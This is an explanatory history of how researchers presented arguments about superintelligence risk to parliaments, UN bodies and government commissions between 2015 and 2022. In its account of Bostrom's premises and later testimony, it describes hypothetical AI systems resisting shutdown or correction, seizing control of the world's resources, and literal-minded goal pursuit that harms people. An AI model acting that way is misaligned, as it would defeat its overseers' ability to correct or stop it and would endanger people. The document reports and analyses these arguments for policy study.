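# Expert testimony on advanced AI risk before legislatures and government commissions, 2015–2022

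## The argument about superintelligence and the ways experts reach officials

Between 2015 and 2022, a small number of researchers and technology executives told parliaments, congressional committees, government commissions and United Nations bodies that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day match or exceed human ability and be hard to control. When they began, existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system was built or trained for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. The witnesses wanted officials to think about two kinds of AI that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most of the intellectual work a person can do, and superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field.

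Much of what these experts said goes back to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in July 2014. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. In 2009 he had started a book about existential risk in general, meaning any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. His colleague Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, that the chapter on AI grew beyond what was planned and became the book.

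### The argument in five premises

1. Machines may reach human-level intelligence. Bostrom names no date. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, quotes its estimate: a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century, with some chance of a much earlier or much later arrival.

2. They may then pass it, perhaps quickly. People can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, none of which works well with brains. Bostrom treats the speed as a fraction: intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Once the system does most of the improving itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Unless the difficulty rises as fast, growth accelerates into an "intelligence explosion".

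3. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A brilliant machine could exist solely to count grains of sand.

4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction. Whatever the goal, the system is likelier to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more to work with. It therefore has a reason to stop its operators switching it off or rewriting it, and this requires no fear of death. Bostrom's name for the idea is instrumental convergence. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

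5. A failure could be irreversible. A system with a large enough lead could take control of the world's resources, and its makers would get no second attempt. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position with that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Humans do have the advantage of moving first.

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the book's reasoning step by step and shows three claims jointly supporting the takeover scenario: the machine's power, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. If orthogonality were false, a sufficiently clever machine might turn out benevolent by itself, and without instrumental convergence, a machine with an odd goal, such as counting sand, might leave everyone alone. If the whole argument holds, the remaining problem is alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers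 or users intend. Literal obedience would not be enough. Brundage repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which an AI instructed to keep people safe and happy seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Early critics mostly disputed the second premise, and Brundage collects three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who went through the book in detail, used funding as a proxy for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who has since become one of the best-known people warning about these risks, thought rising complexity might stall research, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker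 access to knowledge. If Hanson is right, the fifth premise is also weaker, because rival systems could check one that went wrong, but the third and fourth are unaffected.

A more philosophical objection to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework is that great intelligence might bring good goals with it, if there are moral facts and understanding them moves any rational being to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the framework against this objection and three others, including one based on the untidy example of human motives. Bostrom's reply seems right, but it establishes only that a badly motivated superintelligence is possible. How likely one is depends on how people build and train it, which the orthogonality thesis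 does not address.

The argument also did not come with a policy, so a minister could accept all five premises and still not know whether to fund AI research or restrain it. Brundage admired the book but found few concrete suggestions in it. Its main principle is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but Brundage noted that it gives little help in telling which are which. Betz's map even includes an argument from the book for starting serious work on superintelligence early, on the grounds that society will only prepare once such work is visibly under way.

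### The organisations

Five organisations recur in the record. One is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology writer and Oxford benefactor. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides its director. FHI's closing statement describes "administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

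The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, who also sits in the House of Lords. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to its *About us* page. It is now part of a larger Cambridge institute that opened in 2023.

Tallinn was also one of the five founders, with the physicist Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that began in 2014. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave it $10 million for research grants in January 2015, as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported. A much larger gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values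 at $665.8 million. FLI still makes grants and lobbies governments. Its *Finances* page rules out donations from Big Tech.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the five. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and private donors have funded it since. In recent years it has shifted from technical research to public warnings. OpenAI is the only one of the five that builds advanced AI systems. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 and is now among the leading AI companies.

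These bodies were linked by funding and advisers. Brundage records that $1.5 million of Musk's gift to FLI was to go to a centre under Bostrom. FLI later gave CSER $1 million, which let CSER fund a five-year post for its next director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* grant page. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study of the impact of Bostrom's research, lists him as an adviser to both the Cambridge centre and the Singularity Institute. These links don't make their argument wrong, but they do mean that a committee hearing from FHI, CSER and FLI had heard something closer to one opinion than three.

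### What counts as evidence

An expert could reach officials by several routes, and these differed a good deal in what they demanded of either side.

| Route | Who can take part | What the expert has to do | What officials have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral evidence to a select committee or congressional hearing | People the committee invites | Answer members' questions on the record | Publish the record; in Britain the government is expected to reply to the committee's report |
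| Written evidence | Usually anyone | Send a document addressing the inquiry | Decide whether to accept and publish it |
| Request for information (RFI) from a US agency | Anyone | Send a comment by the deadline | Consider the comments; no duty to answer them |
| UN side event | Speakers the organisers choose | Give a talk | Nothing |
| Informal parliamentary group | Speakers the group invites | Give a talk and take questions | Nothing |

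Oral evidence is the most demanding route. On 22 July 2014, the chair of the House of Lords Digital Skills Committee (2014) opened the session by telling witnesses that they were on the record and live on the web, would receive a transcript so they could correct minor errors, and could send more evidence later. The House of Lords now asks for corrections within 14 days and labels transcripts that nobody has yet had the chance to correct. A witness who knowingly misleads a British select committee risks a finding of contempt, and lying to a congressional committee can be a federal crime. Even so, the British government replies to the committee's report, not to the witness, so a point the committee leaves out normally gets no answer.

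Written evidence carries much less weight per page, because nobody has to question the people who wrote it. The front page of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) session lists a joint submission from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a smaller Oxford group. The committee invited one FHI researcher to speak. The American RFI is looser still. A federal agency asks for views before it writes policy or guidance, and professors, trade associations and casual enthusiasts all send their responses to the same inbox.

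At the UN, a side event is a meeting that a member state, an agency or a charity arranges alongside official business. It adopts nothing and binds no one. Britain's all-party parliamentary groups are similar. Members of both Houses form them around a shared interest, but the groups have no powers or official standing, and ministers don't have to reply to their reports. They can, however, give a speaker far more time. Few select committees have spent a whole session on how to make AI safe for humans, but the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes an evening in July 2017 on that single question, with Rees in the chair and Bostrom and a CSER researcher among the speakers.

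Loose wording hides these distinctions. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* describes FHI as advising "the British Parliament and the United Nations", without distinguishing between the two. Sandberg's caption for a photograph from 7 October 2015, "Nick Bostrom at the United Nations", is accurate, but the event was a side-event briefing and no UN body was taking evidence. Bryson (2018), a computer scientist who disagreed with Bostrom on much else, used "testimony" both for remarks on a panel of the parliamentary group on AI and for five pages of written answers to a Lords select committee. Bryson labelled each clearly, but someone who saw only the word on a CV might well picture a witness under cross-examination. Similarly, "submitted evidence to Parliament" can mean answering peers' questions for an hour or emailing a document, and "testified to the UN" may mean only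 giving a talk in a room lent by the UN.

### Two precursors from 2014

Bostrom's appearance before the Digital Skills Committee was formal, and superintelligence almost did not come up. The inquiry concerned Britain's digital workforce. The session notice, UK Parliament's *Is the UK ready for the technologies of the future?* (2014), allotted an hour to a panel of three: a manager from a supercomputing centre, a director of the government's innovation agency, and Bostrom. In his first answer, Bostrom mentioned scenarios in which computers match humans in general intelligence. Nobody followed up, and the next six questions dealt with company boards, productivity, personal data, investment, inequality and skills.

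Lord Giddens, the sociologist, asked Bostrom to "quickly say a bit" about his book, which had been out for less than three weeks. Bostrom said that people rather than gorillas were in charge because of the human brain, and that machines would one day surpass people and become powerful for the same reason. He saw a "fair probability" of this happening by mid-century, or at least by 2100, but stressed that the range of possible dates was wide. He warned of "enormous dangers" and said the key was to set the starting conditions so that humanity could survive. He urged everyone to buy the book for details, and the chair proposed a summer reading list.

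The peers had now heard the first, second and fifth premises, but neither of the two that explain why a powerful machine would do harm. Asked next about jobs, Bostrom added that anyone who cared about humanity's very long-term future might not want faster progress in computing at all, since it would leave less time to prepare. This directly challenged a committee looking for ways to speed up the digital economy, but nobody followed it up, and the innovation director talked about driverless cars. When each witness had to name one change for the government to make, Bostrom proposed a programme to headhunt talented young people from abroad, which the chair called "a controversial note on which to end".

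In the corrected official transcript, Bostrom says there is "a lot more certainty" about the pace of machine intelligence than about ordinary digital innovation, and a few lines later that there is "a great deal of uncertainty" about it. He almost certainly said "uncertainty" the first time too, and was misheard. UK Parliament's *Lords say digital skills will make or break the UK* (2015), which announced the committee's report the following February, led with the skills shortage and an estimate that automation threatened 35% of British jobs within 20 years.

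The other precursor was a chapter by two Oxford philosophers, Beckstead and Ord (2014), titled *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. It appeared in the volume of evidence accompanying *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*, the first annual report of the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, which the Government Office for Science published on 19 November 2014 (Oxford Martin School, 2014). The chapter first uses humanity's long survival to estimate the risk of extinction from natural disasters. Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each one, the odds of surviving so long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or under 2%, so the natural risk per century is probably lower than 1 in 500. (Beckstead and Ord also reported a figure under 2% for *Homo erectus*, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 over 18,000 centuries. The correct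 figure is nearer 3%, which does not weaken the argument.) New technologies have no such track record from which to estimate their risk.

On AI, Beckstead and Ord compared a survey with the conclusions of an expert panel. In 2012 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and respondents gave an 8% chance of an outcome as bad as existential catastrophe. The panel, about 20 leading researchers convened in 2009 by the field's main professional association, was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and wanted the public told that radical outcomes were unlikely. Beckstead and Ord criticised it for giving no reasons and including none of the people who were worried. They also acknowledged that only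 29 researchers had replied to the survey and that people skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting it, but they did not mention that Bostrom ran FHI.

They concluded that nobody could rule out the risk, and asked only for more research and for the government to include long-term AI risk in its horizon-scanning, the routine work of looking for distant threats. In their opening list of dangers, they warn that AI might give "a single country a decisive strategic advantage", a worry any defence ministry would recognise. They discuss loss of control only later, in their account of the 2009 panel. The volume's title page carried a disclaimer that its contents were not the policy of any government, and no department had to reply because the volume was not part of a parliamentary inquiry.

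## The United Nations, from the 2015 briefing to 2022

Eleven months after the Walport volume came out, Bostrom presented the argument about superintelligence to diplomats at UN headquarters in New York. Max Tegmark of FLI also spoke. This was probably the plainest statement of the argument at the UN in these years, though it came late in a meeting on another subject.

### The October 2015 briefing

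The meeting was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Georgia's mission to the UN organised it with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), which works with governments on crime and security. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), Georgia was the first country to adopt a national CBRN plan with the institute's help, and it wanted to share its experience. The audience was 130 people from more than 65 countries. In the recording, Tegmark's talk starts at 1:54:40 and Bostrom's at 2:14:30 (Tegmark, 2015, *AI safety at the United Nations*). The meeting took place while the General Assembly was in session, but it was a side event and not one of the Assembly's own meetings.

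The event took place on 7 October, the date given by both UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), dated Monday 12 October, is consistent with this because it places the event "last week". The technology news site Gizmodo gives 14 October, two days after that notice appeared. The mistake probably comes from the video, which Tegmark posted on the 14th.

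Gizmodo's account of what the two men said is nonetheless the fullest. Both thought AI could do enormous good but worried that it could get out of control. Bostrom defined existential risk for the delegates and told them that all the really big ones are man-made, since humanity has already survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes. Beckstead and Ord had made the same argument to the British government, with numbers. He then discussed how to align superintelligent systems, which he called the "control problem". He said that the solutions that "immediately spring to people's minds" turn out to fail, and that a working one must be found before such a system is built.

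Gizmodo only outlines Tegmark's talk, and adds a passage from an article he had written the year before with Stephen Hawking and two other scientists. The article describes AI that could out-invent human researchers and develop weapons nobody can understand. It argues that what matters in the short term is who controls AI, and in the long term whether anyone can control it.

Bostrom closed by recommending a new field of research on the control problem, staffed by top mathematicians and computer scientists, and close collaboration between the people working on safety and the people building AI. He also wanted everyone with a long-range AI project to adopt a "Common Good Principle", committing them to develop superintelligence for humanity as a whole rather than for particular people or companies. These recommendations gave diplomats little to act on. A government could have funded the research,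 but in Gizmodo's account Bostrom did not ask for a treaty, inspections or a UN body.

Replying for the hosts, UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, addressed a different danger, speaking of a collective duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". According to UNICRI's record of the meeting, AI belonged on a CBRN programme because terrorists might want autonomous machines to deliver chemical or radioactive material. That is a sensible concern for a crime institute, but Bostrom's problem arises even when everyone involved means well, and preventing the theft of a superintelligent system would not make it obey its rightful owners.

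### UNICRI's centre in The Hague

Two years after the briefing, UNICRI had a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, but its AI programme already existed when Bostrom and Tegmark spoke. UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the programme's launch to early 2015, and UNICRI (2017) dates it to 2014. The briefing looks more like one of the programme's early products than its cause. It may still have helped, since UNICRI lists it first among the programme's notable past activities.

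Smith announced the centre on 29 September 2016, during that year's General Assembly. On 7 September 2017, UNICRI signed the agreement for the Netherlands to host it. UNICRI (2019) records a launch celebration in The Hague in July 2019.

A talk from November 2016 gives some idea of how much of the superintelligence argument survived. Irakli Beridze, who now heads the centre, was addressing the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), the slides for the talk, starts with the growth of military robots and moves on to the good AI could do for health, schools and small farmers. The risks follow: a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and unexplained drone flights over French nuclear plants. After these, a single slide is titled "An Existential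 Risk?", and the next is about international law. The slides also put the conversation with Tegmark and Bostrom under the heading "At the General Assembly", so a reader could easily mistake it for Assembly business.

By the time the centre had its host agreement, its description of its own work in UNICRI covered the autonomous use of force, biased algorithms, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, privacy, criminal misuse, and mass unemployment leading to migration and crime. It did not mention losing control of advanced AI. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) describes a meeting on crime, terrorism and security that the centre held at UN headquarters in April 2019, again with Georgia and this time also with INTERPOL. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists deepfakes, facial recognition, online child abuse and terrorist use of the internet among the centre's priorities.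 The page also mentions "unforeseen outcomes", but its example is the autonomous use of force.

UNICRI has a mandate for crime and justice, and its centre seems to do what such an institute should. The centre's work is not evidence that the UN took up the warning about superintelligence.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

FLI and its allies were active for much longer at the UN in Geneva, where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that chooses and attacks its own targets once someone switches it on.

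Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Tegmark's co-authors on the 2014 article, addressed the meeting on 13 April 2015. He had better standing than Bostrom would have in New York six months later, because states had convened the meeting, 90 countries attended, and he was one of the invited experts whose talks opened the sessions. His talk was still fairly weak as official evidence, because the mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provides only for "an informal meeting of experts", after which the chair would write a report on his own responsibility.

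Russell (2022) describes having three jobs that day: to explain autonomy, to judge whether the weapons were feasible, and to weigh their pros and cons. The first seemed easy. The programmer of a chess program does not choose its moves, and the program soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and selects what to capture on its own. An autonomous weapon works the same way and needs neither consciousness nor ill will.

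Russell was surprised by how far off the campaigners thought the weapons were. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates said they could arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The parts already existed, including small aircraft, software that could track people on video, and programs that could make tactical decisions in games. In one respect a weapon is even easier to build than a self-driving car, which must not make mistakes, because a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough.

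Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons was that they could kill on a massive scale. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since none would need a human supervisor, one person could launch them all. Cheap autonomous weapons would therefore become weapons of mass destruction that could also select their victims, such as every man of fighting age in a city or every member of an ethnic group. Russell chose this argument because he hoped to appeal to the self-interest of the governments that mattered, which he doubted moral arguments would sway. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk very much, but the Americans and the British did not.

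*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition pressing for a ban, records the practical questions that followed. Canada asked how lethal autonomous weapons would fit into deterrence, Britain asked what to do when every available choice is bad, and Sierra Leone asked how to keep a human in the loop. Later in the week, the British delegation said that these weapons "do not exist and may never exist".

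Two remarks that week sound like the superintelligence debate. Russia affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons systems. Ireland asked whether a machine might learn something with unintended consequences, and whether the learning was itself dangerous, but Wareham records no answer.

"Control" meant something different in Geneva. Most of the states that spoke in the opening debate wanted "meaningful human control", which concerns whether a person makes the decision to kill. Bostrom's control problem concerns whether people can still correct or stop a system that is pursuing a goal of its own. A drone that on its own finds and kills exactly the people its owner wants dead is not under meaningful human control, but it is still obedient. A ban on autonomous weapons might be a good idea, but it would do little to solve Bostrom's problem, because a superintelligent system could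 escape its makers' control without using a weapon.

In undated slides for a different audience, Russell imagines an advanced alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receiving an out-of-office reply. He had a tactical reason to keep advanced AI separate from autonomous weapons, since he thought journalists' fondness for the *Terminator* films was leading the public to see the weapons as science fiction. Some diplomats were already impatient with loose definitions. The U.S. government's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) notes that some participants seemed to equate the weapons with AI that can teach itself, while others defined them very broadly.

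After the 2015 meeting, Russell concluded that PowerPoint would not win the argument. That July, FLI released an open letter calling for a ban, and 4,667 AI researchers signed it. FLI also paid for *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film just under eight minutes long. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny quadcopter that can pick out and kill chosen people. Swarms of the quadcopters then attack the US Congress and students in several countries, and nobody can tell who sent them.

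Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the opening day of the first formal talks, which 86 countries attended. The screening was not part of those talks. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) lists a two-hour side event by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, starting at one o'clock. ICT4Peace, a group whose staff took part in the week's meetings, observed that the film set the tone for the public debate while the delegations were still discussing the basics.

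The film was only about weapons. FLI's announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), warns of wars that start more easily, cheaper killing, better-equipped terrorists and global instability. The quadcopters in the film do what their owners intend, so the danger is misuse, which is closer to Smith's concern in 2015 than to Bostrom's. Russia's ambassador asked Russell, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. But a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled an armed drone called the Kargu earlier that year, and Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargus had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

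Sean Legassick of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which was trying to build AGI, also spoke at the formal meeting, though again about weapons. On the technology panel, he affirmed the company's support for a ban (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). He argued that war is too unpredictable a setting for a weapon without human control.

By the end of the week, 22 states wanted a ban, while the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel strongly opposed even a political declaration. Because the group worked by consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent one. The delegates did agree that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for using them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. They also agreed to meet for ten more days in 2018.

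In 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered prohibiting only small anti-personnel weapons and letting the great powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. FLI made a second film in time for the 2021 talks, according to *Future of Life Institute* (2021) by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Those talks failed too, and the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute.

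### The Secretary-General's panel and "Our Common Agenda"

Experts also reached the UN through the office of António Guterres, the Secretary-General. In July 2018 he appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who had chaired the Geneva talks, helped to run its secretariat. The panel invited written contributions, and in early 2019 a group of researchers from CSER, FHI and elsewhere, led by Luke Kemp, submitted one.

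Kemp's group asked for much more than Bostrom had in 2015. They proposed a body to coordinate international law on AI, an intergovernmental panel to assess the science, roughly like the UN's climate panel, and a UN research organisation to develop AI in the public interest. The UN could do all of these things. The panel's report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), responded mainly in terms of ethics and accountability. It recommended that people should be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and answer for their use, and that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The last recommendation came almost directly from the weapons debate. Making somebody answer for a machine's decisions assumes that somebody can change them, which people who make the superintelligence argument dispute.

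The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the chapter in the Walport volume, wrote an essay on existential risks for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report* in 2020. He also advised officials before Guterres published "Our Common Agenda", a statement of plans, in September 2021. That advice was private and there is no transcript of it, so it is hard to say which ideas in the document came from Ord and which were already widely discussed after a year and a half of the pandemic.

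In "Our Common Agenda", Guterres used Ord's vocabulary of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. He proposed a regular UN report on global risks, an emergency platform for responding to large crises, and a special envoy for future generations. Researchers who worked on existential risk were delighted, because a Secretary-General had rarely if ever written like this. But these passages are about catastrophe in general. AI comes up elsewhere, in a proposal for limits on autonomous weapons and in a planned Global Digital Compact that might promote regulation of AI in line with shared values. The document gives no sign that AI might be the largest existential risk, although Ord's own book, *The Precipice* (2020), had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, higher than for any other single risk it considered.

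Member states adopted the Compact in September 2024, which included a commitment to a scientific body. That commitment led the General Assembly to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, a group of 40 experts that is the UN's body on AI as of 2026.

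## The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, 2016

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It had earlier asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, which the government could not produce. The British government answers select committee reports, whereas nobody at the UN was obliged to reply to Bostrom or Russell.

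The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee invited evidence on four subjects: jobs and skills, whether Britain was exploiting the technology, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". Evidence about superintelligence fit only under the last. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses in two sessions.

### The written evidence and the Warnock model

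At least five of the submissions came from a small network of researchers and institutions. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project sent one jointly, and the Global Priorities Project also sent its own. CSER co-founder Huw Price and CSER researcher Simon Beard each wrote separately. FHI research fellow Owen Cotton-Barratt sent a follow-up after speaking to the committee at its invitation.

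In their joint submission, the four groups proposed that Britain use its expertise in a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired a government inquiry into in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and embryo research from 1982 to 1984. Her committee's best-known proposal was to ban experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old. Parliament made the ban law in 1990 and created a regulator to enforce it. According to Oxford Martin School (2016), FHI also asked that the government take a broad and global view of AI, that industry and government each create regulatory bodies, and that a standing body bring together researchers, ethicists, companies and ministries.

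Warnock was an understandable model for people worried about a technology that did not exist yet, because her committee of experts and lay people had agreed on a clear limit well before the science reached it. But a laboratory can check whether it is within a 14-day limit, and nobody in 2016 had a comparable measure of how close an AI system was to being dangerous. A commission could also agree on what people should do with a superintelligence without making any progress on how to control one.

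Price was by far the most direct. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* dealt only with the long term and began with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent machine". Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the British economy at £100 billion, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "mega-Keynes". But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

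Price argued that the incentives had changed since 1965. Each step towards such a machine was now worth a lot of money, and some steps also mattered for security, so companies and governments would keep taking them by default, however long it took. He defined superintelligence for the committee and cited Bostrom and Müller's survey of AI researchers. He also quoted Turing's prediction that machines would at some stage "take control".

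His recommendation was more specific than the joint one. He proposed a permanent body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI and advise on it. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term from the start, because otherwise it would always put more immediate concerns ahead of distant ones.

### "Terminator", Asimov and the abyss

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first session on 24 May 2016. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), records that four witnesses spoke ahead of Cotton-Barratt: Rob Buckingham, who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre; the AI researchers Stephen Muggleton and Nick Jennings; and Philip Nelson, who chaired the national research councils. Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, opened with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and asked Jennings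 what was realistic. He replied that AI software was already in everyday use but that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". He asked whether AI could get out of control, even in the "middle distance", like the film's Skynet, a weapons system that becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. Buckingham worried that science fiction would distract the committee from jobs and growth. Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". When Stringer pressed them about the more distant future, Nelson would not rule it out, but said that using the technology well and regulating it properly would prevent such scenarios.

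Skynet was a poor starting point for discussing the risk because Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI to be self-aware or hostile. A witness could dismiss the Terminator scenario without addressing that argument. Jennings's forecast was a more substantial objection because it concerned how far away general AI was, regardless of its motives.

Shortly before Stringer spoke, Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, had asked a better question, one close to a definition of the alignment problem. He asked how anyone could ensure that a system that learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Muggleton said that engineers needed a way to find the exact point of failure and retrain the system. Jennings said that engineers could prove that a fixed program would or would not do certain things, but admitted that for adaptive systems "we do not really know how to do" this in general. When he later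 assured Stringer that nobody in the room would be troubled in their lifetime, no member asked how this fitted with his earlier answer.

Dowd later asked whether engineers could build in an absolute ban on harming humans that overrode every other instruction, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Stuart Armstrong's example of people sealed in concrete coffins for their own safety shows that such a ban would depend on how well the machine identifies what counts as harm. Buckingham called the laws "awesome" and said that Asimov's stories were really about people. Nelson mentioned five newer principles on a research council's website but was reluctant to try to recite them. Blackwood then thanked the panel and asked to "draw us back from the apocalyptic abyss".

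### Cotton-Barratt and Moyes

The second panel consisted of Cotton-Barratt and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, a British group that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable. Blackwood asked them, too, how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident, and turned to surveys of AI researchers. The average expert thought human-level AI as likely as not by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He allowed that people who choose to work on AI might be optimists, but said they knew the technology better than outsiders did. He did not mention that the director of his own institute had co-written the best-known of these surveys. (A later section compares the forecasts with events.)

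This was very different from what Jennings had told the committee an hour or so earlier. Blackwood noticed the 10% figure but put her next question to Moyes, citing a remark by Stephen Hawking and others that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes said that he had "no idea of the future of general intelligence development" and that his own concern, weapons, was "quite a separate issue". The committee did not call Jennings back to ask why his colleagues were so much less certain than he was.

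Moyes spoke only about weapons for the rest of the session, and about a third of the panel's questions were about them. He explained "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners were using in Geneva, as a matter of degree. A commander who picks out a single object for a weapon to hit clearly has control. A commander who tells the weapon to hit any object of a certain type within a small area has less, and one who sends it across a wide area for a long time with a broad list of target types cannot say where it will strike. The laws of war assume that a commander can judge each attack. If a machine moves from vehicle to vehicle across a whole country, Moyes said, the word "attack" covers so much that nobody can make that judgement. Article 36's *Ensuring meaningful human control*, a summary of its written evidence, adds that British policy on these weapons was not based on any wider view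 of AI's role in society.

Cotton-Barratt gave his main advice when Blackwood asked what legislators should be doing now. He said it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively and that they should not try. But he said the rules they made for the next few years should be "robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities", because arrangements tend to last. The advice was sensible but hard to act on, and he did not name any existing or proposed rule that would fail this test.

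He made the principle somewhat more specific in two later answers. When asked about weapons, he suggested that a ban on machines deciding to take lives might be a "natural bright line", worth keeping even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term, though he was not sure. When asked how much autonomy to allow in general, he distinguished between what is safe with today's technology and what people would want even from much more capable systems. He thought machines could make small decisions alone but should consult a person meaningfully about large plans.

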